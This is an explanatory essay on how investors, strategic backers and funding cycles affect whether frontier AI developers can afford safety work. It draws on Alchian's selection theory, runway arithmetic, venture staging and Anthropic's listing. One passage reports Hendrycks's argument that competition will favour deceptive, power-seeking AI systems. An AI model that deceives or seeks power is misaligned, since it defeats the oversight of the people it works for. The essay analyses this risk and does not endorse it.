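# Investor patience, strategic backers and funding cycles: whether money shields AI safety from competition

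## How AI developers are funded and why competition might punish safety

Frontier developers are the handful of companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, began as start-ups. Google and Meta run comparable efforts inside older, very profitable businesses. Training and running these systems takes enormous computing power, and the start-ups have relied heavily on investors to pay for it.

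The same companies spend money on making their systems safe. They employ researchers to study whether a model will follow its instructions when nobody is watching, and testers to look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at helping someone build a weapon. Both groups use computing power that could have gone into a new product, and sometimes a company holds back a finished model while they work. Safety spending here means the staff, computing power, testing and delay that bring in no revenue of their own. Some work called safety does earn money, since a bank will pay more for a chatbot that does not insult its customers. The problem lies with harms that fall on outsiders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international expert review, points out that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, slow to appear or hard to trace to their source. It adds that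 firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind firms that put speed first. Whether a company can keep paying for such work while its rivals do not depends partly on who finances the company.

### The selection argument

Suppose two firms start with equal sales. One spends part of its income on safety and grows 40 percent a year, while the other does no safety work and grows 50 percent. Neither fails, and the gap looks small in any single year, but after ten years the careful firm has only a third of their combined sales. This is an example of selection, the process by which competition makes some firms grow and others shrink or fail, whatever their managers intend. The careful firm can protect its position by copying its rival, but that also ends its safety spending.

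The classic statement of the idea is Alchian (1950), *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*. Alchian argued that businesses cannot work out the most profitable course when the future is uncertain, although economists of the time assumed they did, and that economics does not need them to. Firms try many things for many reasons. Those that make a profit survive, and "those who suffer losses disappear". In his example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago by roads they pick at random, and only one of the roads has any filling stations. Someone who knows where the fuel is can predict which road will still have traffic on it, even though no traveller planned a route.

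This account does not depend on motives. Alchian imagines that wages rise and every businessman tells an interviewer that he has not adjusted his workforce. Even if they are all telling the truth, firms that happen to use less labour will have lower costs, so more of them will survive and the average firm will end up using less labour. If the same reasoning applies to safety researchers, the sincerity of today's founders is poor evidence about which developers will be left in ten years. Imitation speeds up the process. Managers who cannot tell what will work copy whatever the visibly successful firms have in common, partly because an unorthodox decision that goes wrong is hard to excuse. So a developer that is not close to bankruptcy may still shorten its testing because the market leader did so and prospered.

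The standard is relative, though. In Alchian's race analogy, the fastest runner wins "even if all the competitors loaf". If every frontier developer gave the same share of its resources to safety, none would fall behind as a result. The argument holds only if at least one capable rival is willing to forgo safety work.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applied this reasoning to AI. He argues that selection operates on anything, including web browsers, that meets three conditions from biology: individuals differ, later generations resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. He is mainly worried about AI systems, which companies copy, modify and discard, and he expects deceptive and power-seeking systems to spread. He thinks competition between companies creates the pressure, because even if some developers care about safety, others will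 take shortcuts to get an edge. He grants that there are commercial reasons to make models safer but thinks the desire for performance outweighs them. His main evidence is the shift from programs with explicit rules that people could inspect, such as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, to neural networks that even their makers do not fully understand. This shift is good evidence that developers chose performance over transparency, but much weaker evidence that careful companies lose to careless ones, since both kinds made the switch.

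*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that companies with rigorous safety procedures "will be slower and risk being out-competed", and that those that would like to take more care will probably go along with the rest. One of its examples is OpenAI, which started in 2015 as a nonprofit with no obligation to earn a return. In 2019 it adopted a structure that allowed investors a limited profit, because it needed capital to keep up with better-funded rivals. Some of its safety-minded employees later left and founded Anthropic, which also came to believe that it had to sell products. This history fits Alchian's account of imitation better than his account of extinction, because neither organisation went out of business. OpenAI also had no commercial product in 2019, so the pressure came from its need for investors rather than from losing customers to a less scrupulous competitor.

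Some theoretical work suggests that competition can encourage safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, each of which builds a product on it. Competition generally leads the product firms to invest more in safety than would be best for the industry's profits. The supplier may invest too little, because it does not capture the full value of its safety work. Frontier developers are suppliers in this sense, so the result is only mildly reassuring about them. The model also has only one supplier, so it cannot show how competition among suppliers would affect safety. The result does suggest that the selection argument is strongest for safety work that buyers cannot see or do not benefit from.

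### When profit is not the only fuel

Alchian compares firms to travellers who stop when they run out of fuel, which stands for profit. In *Market Competition and Selection*, a survey of the research that followed, Blume and Easley (2007) examine how losses remove a firm. A loss-making firm that funds itself from past earnings closes when those earnings run out, while one that relies on outside money closes when investors refuse to provide more. If all investors had accurate expectations and could trade freely on every possible outcome, they would never finance a firm that didn't maximise profit, so it would never open. But some investors may have mistaken expectations and finance it anyway, in which case its survival depends on how those investors fare.

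The survey also reports a result by the economists Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner that supports holding spare cash. Firms that maximise the expected payout to their owners keep only a limited reserve, which a long enough run of losses will exhaust. The rules that give a firm its best chance of surviving therefore differ from those that maximise expected profit.

In its simple form, the selection argument assumes that firms live on their earnings, but frontier AI start-ups have lived largely on investors' money. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of compulsory insurance for AI developers, describes many of them as start-ups with large revenues and enormous losses. Phillips (2026), in *Anthropic is public, but now comes the hard part*, reports that Anthropic covered much of its computing bill by selling stakes to its suppliers Amazon and Alphabet and by raising cash from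 other investors. This dependence on investors may be easing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's listing documents, calculates that Anthropic still held most of the money it had ever raised and had a positive cash flow in the first half of 2026.

In Blume and Easley's account, an investor who backs a firm that does not maximise profit has made a mistake. Real investors can have better reasons. They may sell the developer its computing power, believe that a reputation for safety will eventually be profitable, or expect a company with high costs today to be worth much more later. Whatever the reason, their money can act as a buffer, meaning money or control that lets a firm bear a competitive disadvantage without failing or losing its position. The strength of that buffer depends a good deal on what the company has promised in return.

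### Who supplies the money, and what the company owes them

A start-up's early money usually comes from venture capital funds, which pool money from pension funds, universities and wealthy families to buy shares in young companies. Many of those companies fail, so a fund relies on a few very large successes. It invests through a funding round, in which a company sells new shares to private investors at an agreed valuation, or price for the whole company. The company doesn't have to repay the investors by a set date. They make their return when someone buys the company or its shares reach the stock market, and they often have a right to get their money back before the founders are paid if the company sells for a low price. They can't wait indefinitely, because a fund typically promises to close and pay its own investors after about ten years.

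A hypothetical laboratory has $600 million in the bank. Each month it receives $20 million from customers and spends $50 million, including $5 million on safety. Its cash burn, the cash it spends beyond what it takes in, is $30 million a month. Its runway, the time until the cash runs out, is therefore 20 months; without the safety work it would be 24. Investors then put in $900 million at a valuation of $6 billion, including the new money. They now own 15 percent of the laboratory, and its runway is 50 months with the safety work included. At that valuation, selling shares to fund a year of safety work ($60 million) means giving up 1 percent of the company. At a valuation of $2 billion, the same work would mean giving up 3 percent, which is one reason investors' mood matters even to a laboratory with plenty of cash.

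Strategic investors are companies that invest partly for business reasons. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, the parent of Google, have all bought stakes in developers that rent their computers. Their shares also have no repayment date, and because they invest their own money, they have no ten-year deadline for returning it. But they may want other things from a developer much sooner, such as access to its models or a compute commitment, which is a contract to pay for computing capacity in future years, often whether or not the developer uses it. They do not always receive voting rights. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a company files with the US regulator before it sells shares to the public, describes a class of non-voting shares held primarily by strategic business partners.

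A company that borrows must pay interest and repay the loan on fixed dates, however its research is going. If it misses a payment, its lenders may be able to seize assets or force it into bankruptcy. Lenders earn no more than the agreed interest even if the company is very successful, so they prefer steady cash flow to bold plans. Young companies with losses and few assets struggle to borrow from ordinary banks, but specialised lenders do serve them, often in exchange for warrants, which are rights to buy shares later.

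The last source is the public. In a listing, or initial public offering (IPO), a company sells shares to the public for the first time, and the shares then trade on a stock exchange. Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) describes it as the first major AI laboratory to list. A listed company does not have to repay its shareholders, or pay them a dividend unless its board declares one, but it must give them accounts every quarter and prompt notice of important events. Shareholders who dislike what they read can sell the same day. Their selling takes no cash out of the company, but if it lowers the share price, the company will raise less from its next sale of new shares, and employees who hold stock will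 become poorer. A listing also lets earlier investors sell their shares. Anthropic's filing allowed existing holders to sell alongside the company, which receives nothing from those sales.

Google's and Meta's AI laboratories are somewhat different because they rely mainly on advertising profits. If they have a patient backer, it is a parent company that already reports to the stock market every quarter.

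### What a buffer might protect

People who say that money protects safety can mean different things. The most modest claim is that a well-funded firm can spend on safety and survive. Employing a few hundred safety researchers will not put a developer with five years of funding out of business next year, and anyone can check this because bankruptcies are public.

A developer's place at the frontier is harder to protect, because it depends on how fast rivals move. When investors fund every leading developer equally generously, each can pay for a bigger training run, but none can slow down without losing ground to the others. Safety testing also takes time. Investors can pay the testing team's salaries, but if testing delays a release by two months, they cannot give back the time in which a rival had the better model on sale. Extra money may shorten the testing if there is more computing power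 available to buy.

A developer can also cut its safety budget while it is solvent and in the lead, because its managers decide from week to week whether scarce chips go to safety tests or to the next model. If the company has a large enough cash buffer, they can no longer claim that it cannot afford the work, but the money does not oblige them to do it. The safety budget is also the hardest of the three for outsiders to observe, because developers seldom publish what they spend on safety.

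Opinions on how investors' money affects safety fall into roughly four groups. The first holds that patient capital, money from investors who accept years of losses or delay without forcing a change of course, gives developers room for safety work that customers would never pay for. The second replies that investors provide the money to win a race, so they reward speed over caution from the start. The third thinks the protection is real but will end when funding becomes scarce or developers go public. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly argues that quarterly pressure on public companies leaves little room for safety work that takes months or years. The fourth believes that public markets and financial discipline do not harm safety and may even help, since a company that sells shares to the public has to disclose its risks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*,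 notes that Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

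## The case that patient money protects safety work

People who believe that patient capital protects safety work can accept most of Alchian's argument. They agree that competition removes firms that run out of money, but they think a well-funded developer is far from running out, and that its safety work costs too little to bring it much closer. Economists worked out much of this reasoning decades ago in studies of department stores, price wars and Hungarian state factories.

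### Slack, deep pockets and soft budgets

Richard Cyert and James March, in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), described a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers, each of whom needs a certain payment to stay. A successful firm usually has money left over after making these payments, which they called organizational slack. Some of it goes on higher wages or bigger offices than the firm needs, and some on projects that a department badly wants but managers would reject in a lean year. Safety research at an AI developer fits this last description well, since customers do not ask for most of it but some staff care about it a great deal. If those staff would leave without it, part of the safety budget is a payment needed to keep them, like their salaries, rather than slack.

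A firm whose sales fall can also use up its slack before it cuts anything essential. This is less reassuring for safety teams, because Cyert and March expected managers in trouble to look for savings in departments whose contribution is hard to calculate, such as research.

Patrick Bolton and David Scharfstein showed in 1990 how the terms of a firm's funding can encourage a rival to try to drive it out of business. In their model, a young firm needs outside money twice. Its investors cannot verify its profits, so they threaten to withhold the second payment if it reports a poor first year. Without that threat, the managers could keep the profits and claim the firm had earned little. A rival with large reserves can exploit this by cutting its prices until the young firm really does have a poor first year. The investors then withdraw and the firm closes. Investors can thwart the rival by agreeing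 in advance to keep paying after a bad year, but this weakens their hold over the managers.

A richer rival could use the same tactic against an AI laboratory by selling access to its models below cost just as the laboratory was trying to raise money. If backers had already committed several years of funding, the rival would have much less reason to try, and the laboratory would have less reason to answer every competing release with a hasty one. But a careless developer with a rich parent company could also sell below cost to outlast a careful start-up.

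The Hungarian economist János Kornai developed the idea of a soft budget constraint around 1980. State-owned factories in socialist Hungary rarely closed when they lost money, because the government covered their losses with subsidies, tax relief or easy loans. Their managers came to expect a rescue and gave little thought to costs. An AI developer might also expect a rescue if its suppliers had invested so much in it that they would rather put in more money than let it fail. It would then have little financial reason to cut its safety team, because its backers would cover the cost anyway.

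Kornai meant the idea as a criticism. Managers who did not fear losses asked for more of everything, especially new factories and equipment, until the economy ran short of labour and materials. Frontier developers face a similar shortage of advanced chips, so even a safety team with generous backers may not get enough chips.

### When the cost of safety decides survival

A laboratory with cash of 100 that burns 20 a year has a runway of five years. Spending another 2 a year on safety would shorten the runway to about four and a half years. If the laboratory closes its next funding round or becomes profitable within four years, it survives with or without the safety work. It could spend as much as 5 a year on safety, because cash of 100 lasts four years at a burn of 25.

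In general, a laboratory with cash C, monthly safety spending s and other monthly spending b runs out of money after C/(b + s) months, or after C/b months if it spends nothing on safety. The safety spending therefore determines whether the laboratory survives only if T, the time until new money arrives, falls between those two times. In the example, this window is less than six months.

| Situation | New money arrives after | Runway without safety work | Runway with safety work | Which laboratory survives |
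|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 4 years | 5.0 years | 4.5 years | Both |
| Investors hesitate | 4.8 years | 5.0 years | 4.5 years | Only the one without safety work |
| Starting cash is 85 | 4 years | 4.3 years | 3.9 years | Only the one without safety work |
| Funding dries up | 6 years | 5.0 years | 4.5 years | Neither |
| Other burn doubles to 40 | 4 years | 2.5 years | 2.4 years | Neither |

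When a developer's other spending doubles, cutting the safety budget would extend its runway by only about six weeks. The developer is in trouble because of its computing bills, but its managers might cut safety anyway, since they can close a team much faster than they can get out of a compute commitment.

Nobody knows when the money will come. If it were equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years, a laboratory without safety work would survive 50 percent of the time and one with it about 45 percent. Selection would still favour the laboratory without safety work, but weakly, and with only a handful of companies at the frontier, luck could easily matter more.

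The result is much less favourable if safety work takes time as well as money. Suppose longer testing delays the laboratory's products, its sales grow more slowly, and investors wait for better figures before committing. The next funding round slips from four years to 4.8, but the laboratory runs out of cash at 4.5. Without the delay, it could have spent the same amount and still reached the next round. So the argument from runway is strongest for research that runs alongside product development, and weakest for tests that delay a release.

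### Amodei's version of the argument

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants developers to accept that kind of delay. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his company set out to show that it is possible to "build carefully and succeed commercially", and that it has tried to put "prudence over profit". He relies less on investors' patience than the economic theories do. In his account, a careful company can support itself commercially and force its rivals to compete on safety.

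Amodei argues in the essay that paying for safety research is no longer enough, because AI has begun to speed up its own development. He says developers should also slow the growth of their models' abilities so that safety work can keep up. He proposes three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the access of an employee, developers in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The other two depend on other people, and he says coordination would let developers take the time they need "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

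If money fully protected Anthropic from competition, the company could slow down alone and live on its reserves. Amodei has reasons besides money for not wanting to, since a pause at one company would not stop its rivals from building something dangerous, and he fears that authoritarian states would get ahead. Still, his call for common limits implies that a solvent developer can lose its position by being careful.

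Amodei's answer to that problem is what he calls a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) describes how it works in recruitment. When a candidate joins because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This reverses the imitation Alchian described. A company with money to spare can adopt a costly practice first, and if its rivals copy it, the disadvantage disappears. The mechanism seems most likely to work for practices that job candidates can see and care about, and less likely to work for a decision to delay a lucrative model.

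Amodei also says that Anthropic has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. This is a stronger claim than saying the company has a large safety budget, because it concerns Anthropic's competitive position as well as its solvency. He acknowledges that although leading the industry gives Anthropic more influence over its rivals, "being ahead also accelerates the field".

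He linked money and safety most directly on 19 November, the day Anthropic listed. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), he promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that the company's systems were safe, and said that its stronger financial position "strengthens our resolve to do the right thing". Anthropic had just raised $26 billion in a private sale of shares, on top of the record sum from the listing, so it could afford to wait a few months. Whether it will depends on its managers and the people who can overrule them, and legal scholars told NPR that a falling share price could cloud such decisions.

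In a television interview the same day, Amodei compared AI's recent progress to a car that used to go at 60 miles an hour and could now reach 200. He said Anthropic would drive at perhaps 90 and use the surplus to build its models properly. This is close to what Cyert and March meant by slack, except that the spare resource is speed. But 90 is still 50% faster than before. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) reports his remark alongside a finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Amodei's speeds were only an analogy, but the finding suggests that much of the surplus has so far gone into moving faster.

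### A laboratory with no customers

Safe Superintelligence has relied on investors far more completely than Anthropic has. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, announced it with two co-founders in June 2024. They planned to build a single product, a safe AI far more capable than people, and to sell nothing before it was ready. On its website, the company promises that its business model will keep safety and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures", but it also promises to advance the technology "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. Hetzner (2024), covering the launch for Fortune, noted that it was unclear how the company would pay its bills or earn its investors a return.

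Sutskever explained the attraction of the plan to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. He said that companies with products have to join a "rat race" that forces difficult trade-offs on them, whereas a laboratory without a product can concentrate on research and come out only when it is ready. He had raised $3 billion, much less than his main rivals, but he thought the gap in research spending was smaller than it looked because they spend a lot of their money on running models for customers and on the engineers and salespeople needed to serve them. Patel pointed out that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever replied that OpenAI and others had to divide their computing power among many more projects. When Patel asked how the company would make money, Sutskever said that the answer would reveal itself.

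Even so, when asked whether he still meant to go straight to superintelligence, Sutskever said "Maybe". He thought the work might take too long, and he had come to believe that people need to see powerful AI in use before they can understand it. Patel also objected that aircraft and Linux became safer largely because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them. Sutskever agreed that any release should be gradual. If Patel is right, a laboratory that does without customers to protect its safety work also loses some of the evidence that the work needs.

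In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia invested in Safe Superintelligence, which called the investment substantial. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, reports that the laboratory still had no product or revenue and that investors valued it at $32 billion. The laboratory planned to use the money to increase its computing power tenfold within a year, saying "our research is worth scaling". The announcement described growth, though the extra computing power may well serve safety research too.

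Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (late August 2026) puts Nvidia's investment at about $5 billion and the total raised at $7 billion. Both figures are rough, since Nvidia disclosed nothing and Sutskever had already raised $3 billion. Globes also reports, without naming a source, that some investors were believed to be pressing him to show progress towards a product. One investor, Gavin Baker of the fund Atreides, said the first model would come out within about a week, but no launch appears to have followed by early December.

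Safe Superintelligence has survived for more than two years without a sale, which no firm in Alchian's simple model could do. It does not have to compete for customers, but it still has to compete for investors, and without revenue it has no other source of money if they become impatient. Anthropic is less dependent on new funding because it has revenue, but that revenue comes from customers who can switch to a faster-moving rival.

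### Where the spare money goes

A developer that can easily afford safety work may still prefer to spend the money on growth. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, calls the race to win market share and attract investors' cash "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes", and adds that Anthropic is currently winning it. If investors' money is one of the prizes, raising more of it does not take a company out of the race. Similarly, the managers of Kornai's factories mostly used their freedom from losses to expand.

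Supporters of patient capital can reply that safety spending often rises as a company grows. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year, of which $500 million goes to safety. It raises more money, doubles its total spending and increases the safety budget to $750 million. Its safety researchers now have 50 percent more money, but their share of total spending has fallen from 5 percent to 3.75 percent. The company has become safer if they mainly need a fixed set of tools and methods, but they may be falling behind if each more capable model brings new dangers to study. If the company published its safety spending and safety computing power on the same basis every year, outsiders could see which way it was moving, though not whether the amount was enough.

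Release decisions would be better evidence, because delay is the burden of safety work that money offsets least. The useful cases are those in which a company kept testing a finished model even though a rival had just launched a better one. If the company tested for longer after a large funding round than before, that would support the idea that the money gave it more time, and shorter tests would count against it. Checking Amodei's claim about lost revenue and a lost lead would require knowing what Anthropic held back, for how long, and what it expected to earn.

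It would also help to know what a developer cuts first when it misses a sales target but still has plenty of cash. If it cuts the safety team's staff or chips, lack of money cannot be the reason. Outsiders rarely see such decisions, but the evaluators Amodei wants inside every frontier company might, if they had access to budgets and chip allocations as well as models.

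## The case that investors themselves reward speed over caution

A developer that depends on investors has to raise money again every year or two. People who think investors reward speed over caution argue that developers still compete, but for investors rather than customers. In their view, investors now decide which developers grow, and they prefer the ones growing fastest. Karpf hinted at this when he counted investors' money among the prizes of the race.

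### Money in instalments

*Team Production in Venture Capital Investing*, a study of the failed computer company GO Corporation, describes how venture funds usually stage their financing, giving a start-up only enough money to reach its next milestone. Suppose a laboratory receives enough for 18 months. After about a year, its managers go back to investors, usually with sales figures and test results for their latest model. The investors compare these with the results of other laboratories they could fund, then pay a higher price per share than last time, pay a lower one, or decline to invest.

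Investing in stages protects investors who can't tell from outside whether a research team is doing well. *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital* (Gompers, 1995) examined 794 venture-backed firms and found that investors checked more often on firms in industries with few physical assets and heavy research spending. AI laboratories fit that description, although the largest now raise so much at once that they could go for years between rounds.

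The way funds earn money gives them a reason to seek growth in particular. Aguirre (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Venture Capital*, reports that about 6 percent of a fund's investments produce about 60 percent of its returns, and that its managers usually keep a fifth of the profits. Suppose a careful plan would certainly triple an investor's money, while a rushed one has a one-in-five chance of multiplying it by 20 and otherwise loses everything. The rushed plan returns four times the stake on average, so a fund with dozens of such investments should prefer it, though founders with only one company might not. The fund also can't lose more than it put in, even if the rushed plan fails by harming other people.

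Funds also want their returns early. A tenfold return is 58 percent a year if it takes five years and 47 percent if it takes six. But a ten-week delay would only lower the 58 percent to 56, so comparison with rivals explains any impatience with a few extra weeks of testing better than a fund's deadline does.

### How a careful developer loses a round

Suppose two developers each have annual revenue of $1 billion. One triples its revenue each year, while the other tests its models for longer and multiplies its revenue by 2.7 a year. Both seek new funding after two years.

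| | Faster developer | Careful developer | Careful developer is behind by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue after one year | $3.0 billion | $2.7 billion | 10% |
| Revenue after two years | $9.0 billion | $7.3 billion | 19% |
| Valuation if investors pay 30 times revenue for both | $270 billion | $219 billion | 19% |
| Valuation if they pay 30 times for the leader and 20 times for the runner-up | $270 billion | $146 billion | 46% |
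| Money from selling 10% of the company at those last valuations | $27 billion | $14.6 billion | 46% |

The multiples are invented, but investors could reasonably pay more for a higher-ranked company if they expect the leader to attract the best researchers and most of the customers.

Even if the careful developer has enough cash to avoid bankruptcy, it can still lose its place at the frontier. If it holds $10 billion and burns $2 billion a year, it can operate for another five years. But to raise the same $27 billion as its rival, it would have to sell 18.5 percent of the company instead of 10. If it sells only 10 percent, it will raise $14.6 billion and have to settle for a smaller training run, which may slow its growth further. If its revenue grows only 2.5 times in the third year, it will end that year about a third smaller than its rival.

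When revenue triples every year, a five-week delay is enough to cut that year's growth from a multiple of 3 to 2.7. That makes the example alarming, because five weeks is not a long time to test a powerful model. But it suggests a defence, since after two years the careful developer is only ten weeks behind, and investors who understood the reason might overlook the delay. The example also assumes that the extra testing wins no customers.

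People who follow these companies watch growth closely. Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic's revenue grew 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026, a rate that would more than quadruple it in a year, and wrote that this "was not good growth". Prediction markets marked the company down by about 4 percent. He thought they would have reacted more strongly if traders had not already known that its models had slipped against OpenAI's. Investors also measure other founders against the pace set by the new group of well-funded AI companies, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026).

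### What happens to a start-up's other aims

Aguirre's study offers the closest look at how this pressure works inside a company. She spent more than five years following six start-ups with both social and financial goals, and drew on about 150 interviews. She found that all six shifted their attention towards growth and a profitable sale or listing after venture money arrived. Managers often told themselves they would return to their social aims when the company had more resources.

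One start-up had planned to sell fresh food in rich neighbourhoods and use the profits to serve poor ones. After it took venture money, including some from socially minded investors, its founder dropped the poorer areas. An employee running a project for children there had to abandon it under a new rule: "if it's not profitable, we can't do it". The company eventually raised more than $100 million.

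Another example was Buffer, which makes tools for managing social media accounts. Its founder took only $3.5 million from investors, gave them no board seat and chose a lead investor with a stated commitment to social goals. Buffer became very profitable, but its slower growth still caused conflict. The founder eventually spent $3.3 million, about half the company's cash, to buy out nearly all of its investors. Aguirre concludes that investors have influence beyond their formal rights because founders expect to need them again. In AI, Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board in November 2023 but still helped reverse the board's dismissal of Sam Altman.

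A study of six companies can show how this happens but not how often, as Aguirre acknowledges. A four-day week for software staff is also very different from tests for dangerous AI abilities. But an AI developer would, if anything, find it harder to buy out investors as Buffer did. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Anthropic had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. At that price, buying back even a tenth of the company would cost $96.5 billion.

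According to The State of AI, Coxon, a departing Anthropic employee, had joined the company for its reputation for safety and still considered the work there sincere, but said it was hard to protect when competitors were moving. He was talking about rivals rather than investors, though the two pressures are difficult to separate when investors fund companies for being ahead.

### More money, faster race

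More investment overall may also bring dangerous abilities sooner, whichever developer is in the lead, because it pays for larger training runs for everyone. Suppose a reliable way of checking such models is three years away and the models that need it are four years away. More money brings the models forward to two and a half years. Safety research gets more money and speeds up too, but some experiments have to wait for others, so the checking method still takes two years and nine months. It then arrives three months after the models that need it, instead of a year before them.

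Abundant money also funds new competitors. Rosenberg and Kotite, partners in a venture capital firm, count more than $40 billion raised since 2024 by new researcher-led frontier laboratories. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) describes one such laboratory that raised $1.03 billion before it was three months old. If each of five developers had an independent 10 percent chance of releasing a dangerous model too early, the chance of at least one doing so would be 41 percent. With ten developers, it would be 65 percent.

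Those percentages count only developers that can reach the frontier, and many newcomers may not. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* studied six newcomers and forecast that three would not reach the frontier until the mid to late 2030s. Venture money has also become more concentrated. *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026) reports that AI took 82.7 percent of the value of US venture deals in the first nine months of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic received 43 percent of the world's venture money in the first half of the year, according to Huxiu's *2026年前三季度全球初创融资达6790亿美元，美国风投资金转向AI算力与国防产能* (2026). For now, bigger training runs at the leading companies seem a more serious worry than the number of new companies.

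Companies may also have to promise speed to raise money. In April 2023, TechCrunch reported on a pitch in which Anthropic told investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch up. Three years later, Mowshowitz, a writer who worries about AI catastrophe, found a similar message in the company's listing documents. In his reading, the business plan centers on using AI to improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals otherwise. He also accuses Anthropic of "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety". This criticism is serious because a company that hides those costs from investors gives them no chance to accept them. It is weaker evidence about the investors, since Anthropic could have misjudged what they wanted to hear.

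When money is plentiful, investors may also check start-ups less carefully. Dyck, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Venture Fraud*, collected 614 cases in which venture-backed American start-ups faced allegations of fraud. An increase of one standard deviation in industry valuations at the time a start-up first raised venture money went with a 27 percent higher rate of fraud later. However, start-ups whose founders controlled the board were 88 percent more likely to commit fraud than those where investors had control or shared it. Investors can evidently restrain a reckless founder, at least when they are among the victims, but they have less reason to do so when the harm would fall on other people.

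### Investors and customers who pay for reliability

The main reply is that caution can attract investors. Anthropic's 2022 investor presentation "led with safety, not capability", as Dominguez puts it, while other AI companies were showing what their models could do. The company had a waiting list of 2,500 companies but no product. Four years later Anthropic, the developer best known for caution, had overtaken OpenAI in valuation, which would be surprising if investors always punished caution.

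Business customers may also be slower to leave than the growth example implies. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that a lead on benchmarks fades within months, but that customers who have built Anthropic's coding tool into their software and compliance systems can't easily replace it. If so, a developer ten weeks behind its rival would keep most of its existing customers, though it might still miss out on new ones.

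These customers pay mostly to protect themselves. Dotan, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger*, describe OpenAI and Anthropic seeking large revenues from cyber-defence while a hacking incident involving OpenAI prompted arguments about rogue AI. Start-ups that sell safety can also raise money, but much less. AIUC raised $40 million, according to The CODEW's *Startup Funding Watch* (2026), while Anthropic's May round was about 1,600 times as large. None of this money pays for work that mainly protects outsiders.

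A better objection to the investor-pressure view is that some investors have not insisted on growth. Safe Superintelligence raised money three times without selling anything. The Information concluded that investors in such laboratories must be looking at more than projected revenue. Rosenberg and Kotite think these investors were backing the people and their goal. Such backing could leave room for caution, but it could equally be a bet that a famous researcher will reach superintelligence first.

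Anthropic's May round fits both accounts. The company was then restricting Mythos, its most capable model, to selected users who were looking for flaws in their own software, because it feared that hackers would misuse it. Investors still paid a record price. But they gave up very little by tolerating the delay, because Anthropic said it expected to offer models of that class to all customers "in the coming weeks", and Tech Brew reports that the company's revenue had grown fivefold in five months.

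A better test would be a safety delay that reduced profit. Anthropic's shares have traded daily since its listing in November, so if it postpones a model for safety reasons, analysts can compare the fall in its market value with the expected loss of profit. If the delay costs $2 billion in profit and the company loses $40 billion in value beyond any fall in the wider market, investors are probably punishing it for falling behind competitors, unless they have also learned that the model is worse than they thought. A fall of about $2 billion would suggest that they tolerate caution. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, written before the listing, advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases, although it also called safety central to the company's brand.

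The terms of private funding rounds would also be useful evidence. If later instalments depend on revenue or on beating a rival's model, investors are paying for speed, whatever they say about safety. A contract that released money only after a model passed an outside safety test, and kept the developer's valuation unchanged during the wait, would be strong evidence that investors don't reward speed over caution.

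## The case that the protection ends when money tightens or shares are listed

Even an investor willing to pay for a slower release can run out of money or sell their stake. Some people therefore expect the protection to end when funding becomes scarce or when AI developers list their shares.

### Why investors leave together

Venture capital goes through booms and busts, even though a fund has ten years to make its returns and so ought to be able to ignore a bad year on the stock market. *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing* (Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2021) describes booms in electronics in the 1960s, personal computers and biotechnology in the 1980s, the internet in the late 1990s and, more recently, clean energy and cryptocurrencies. One reason is that funds make many of their best returns by listing companies, and even a private buyer will offer less if a company can't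 list instead. When share prices fall, start-ups in many funds lose value at the same time.

Funds also depend on each other, because a start-up usually needs several rounds and few funds can pay for all of them. *Financing Risk and Innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2017) uses the term "financing risk" for the danger that a sound company fails because later investors are absent, even though its own prospects have not changed. In the paper's model, each fund tries to guess whether others will invest in the next round. A fund that expects them to stay away may stay away too, making the forecast come true.

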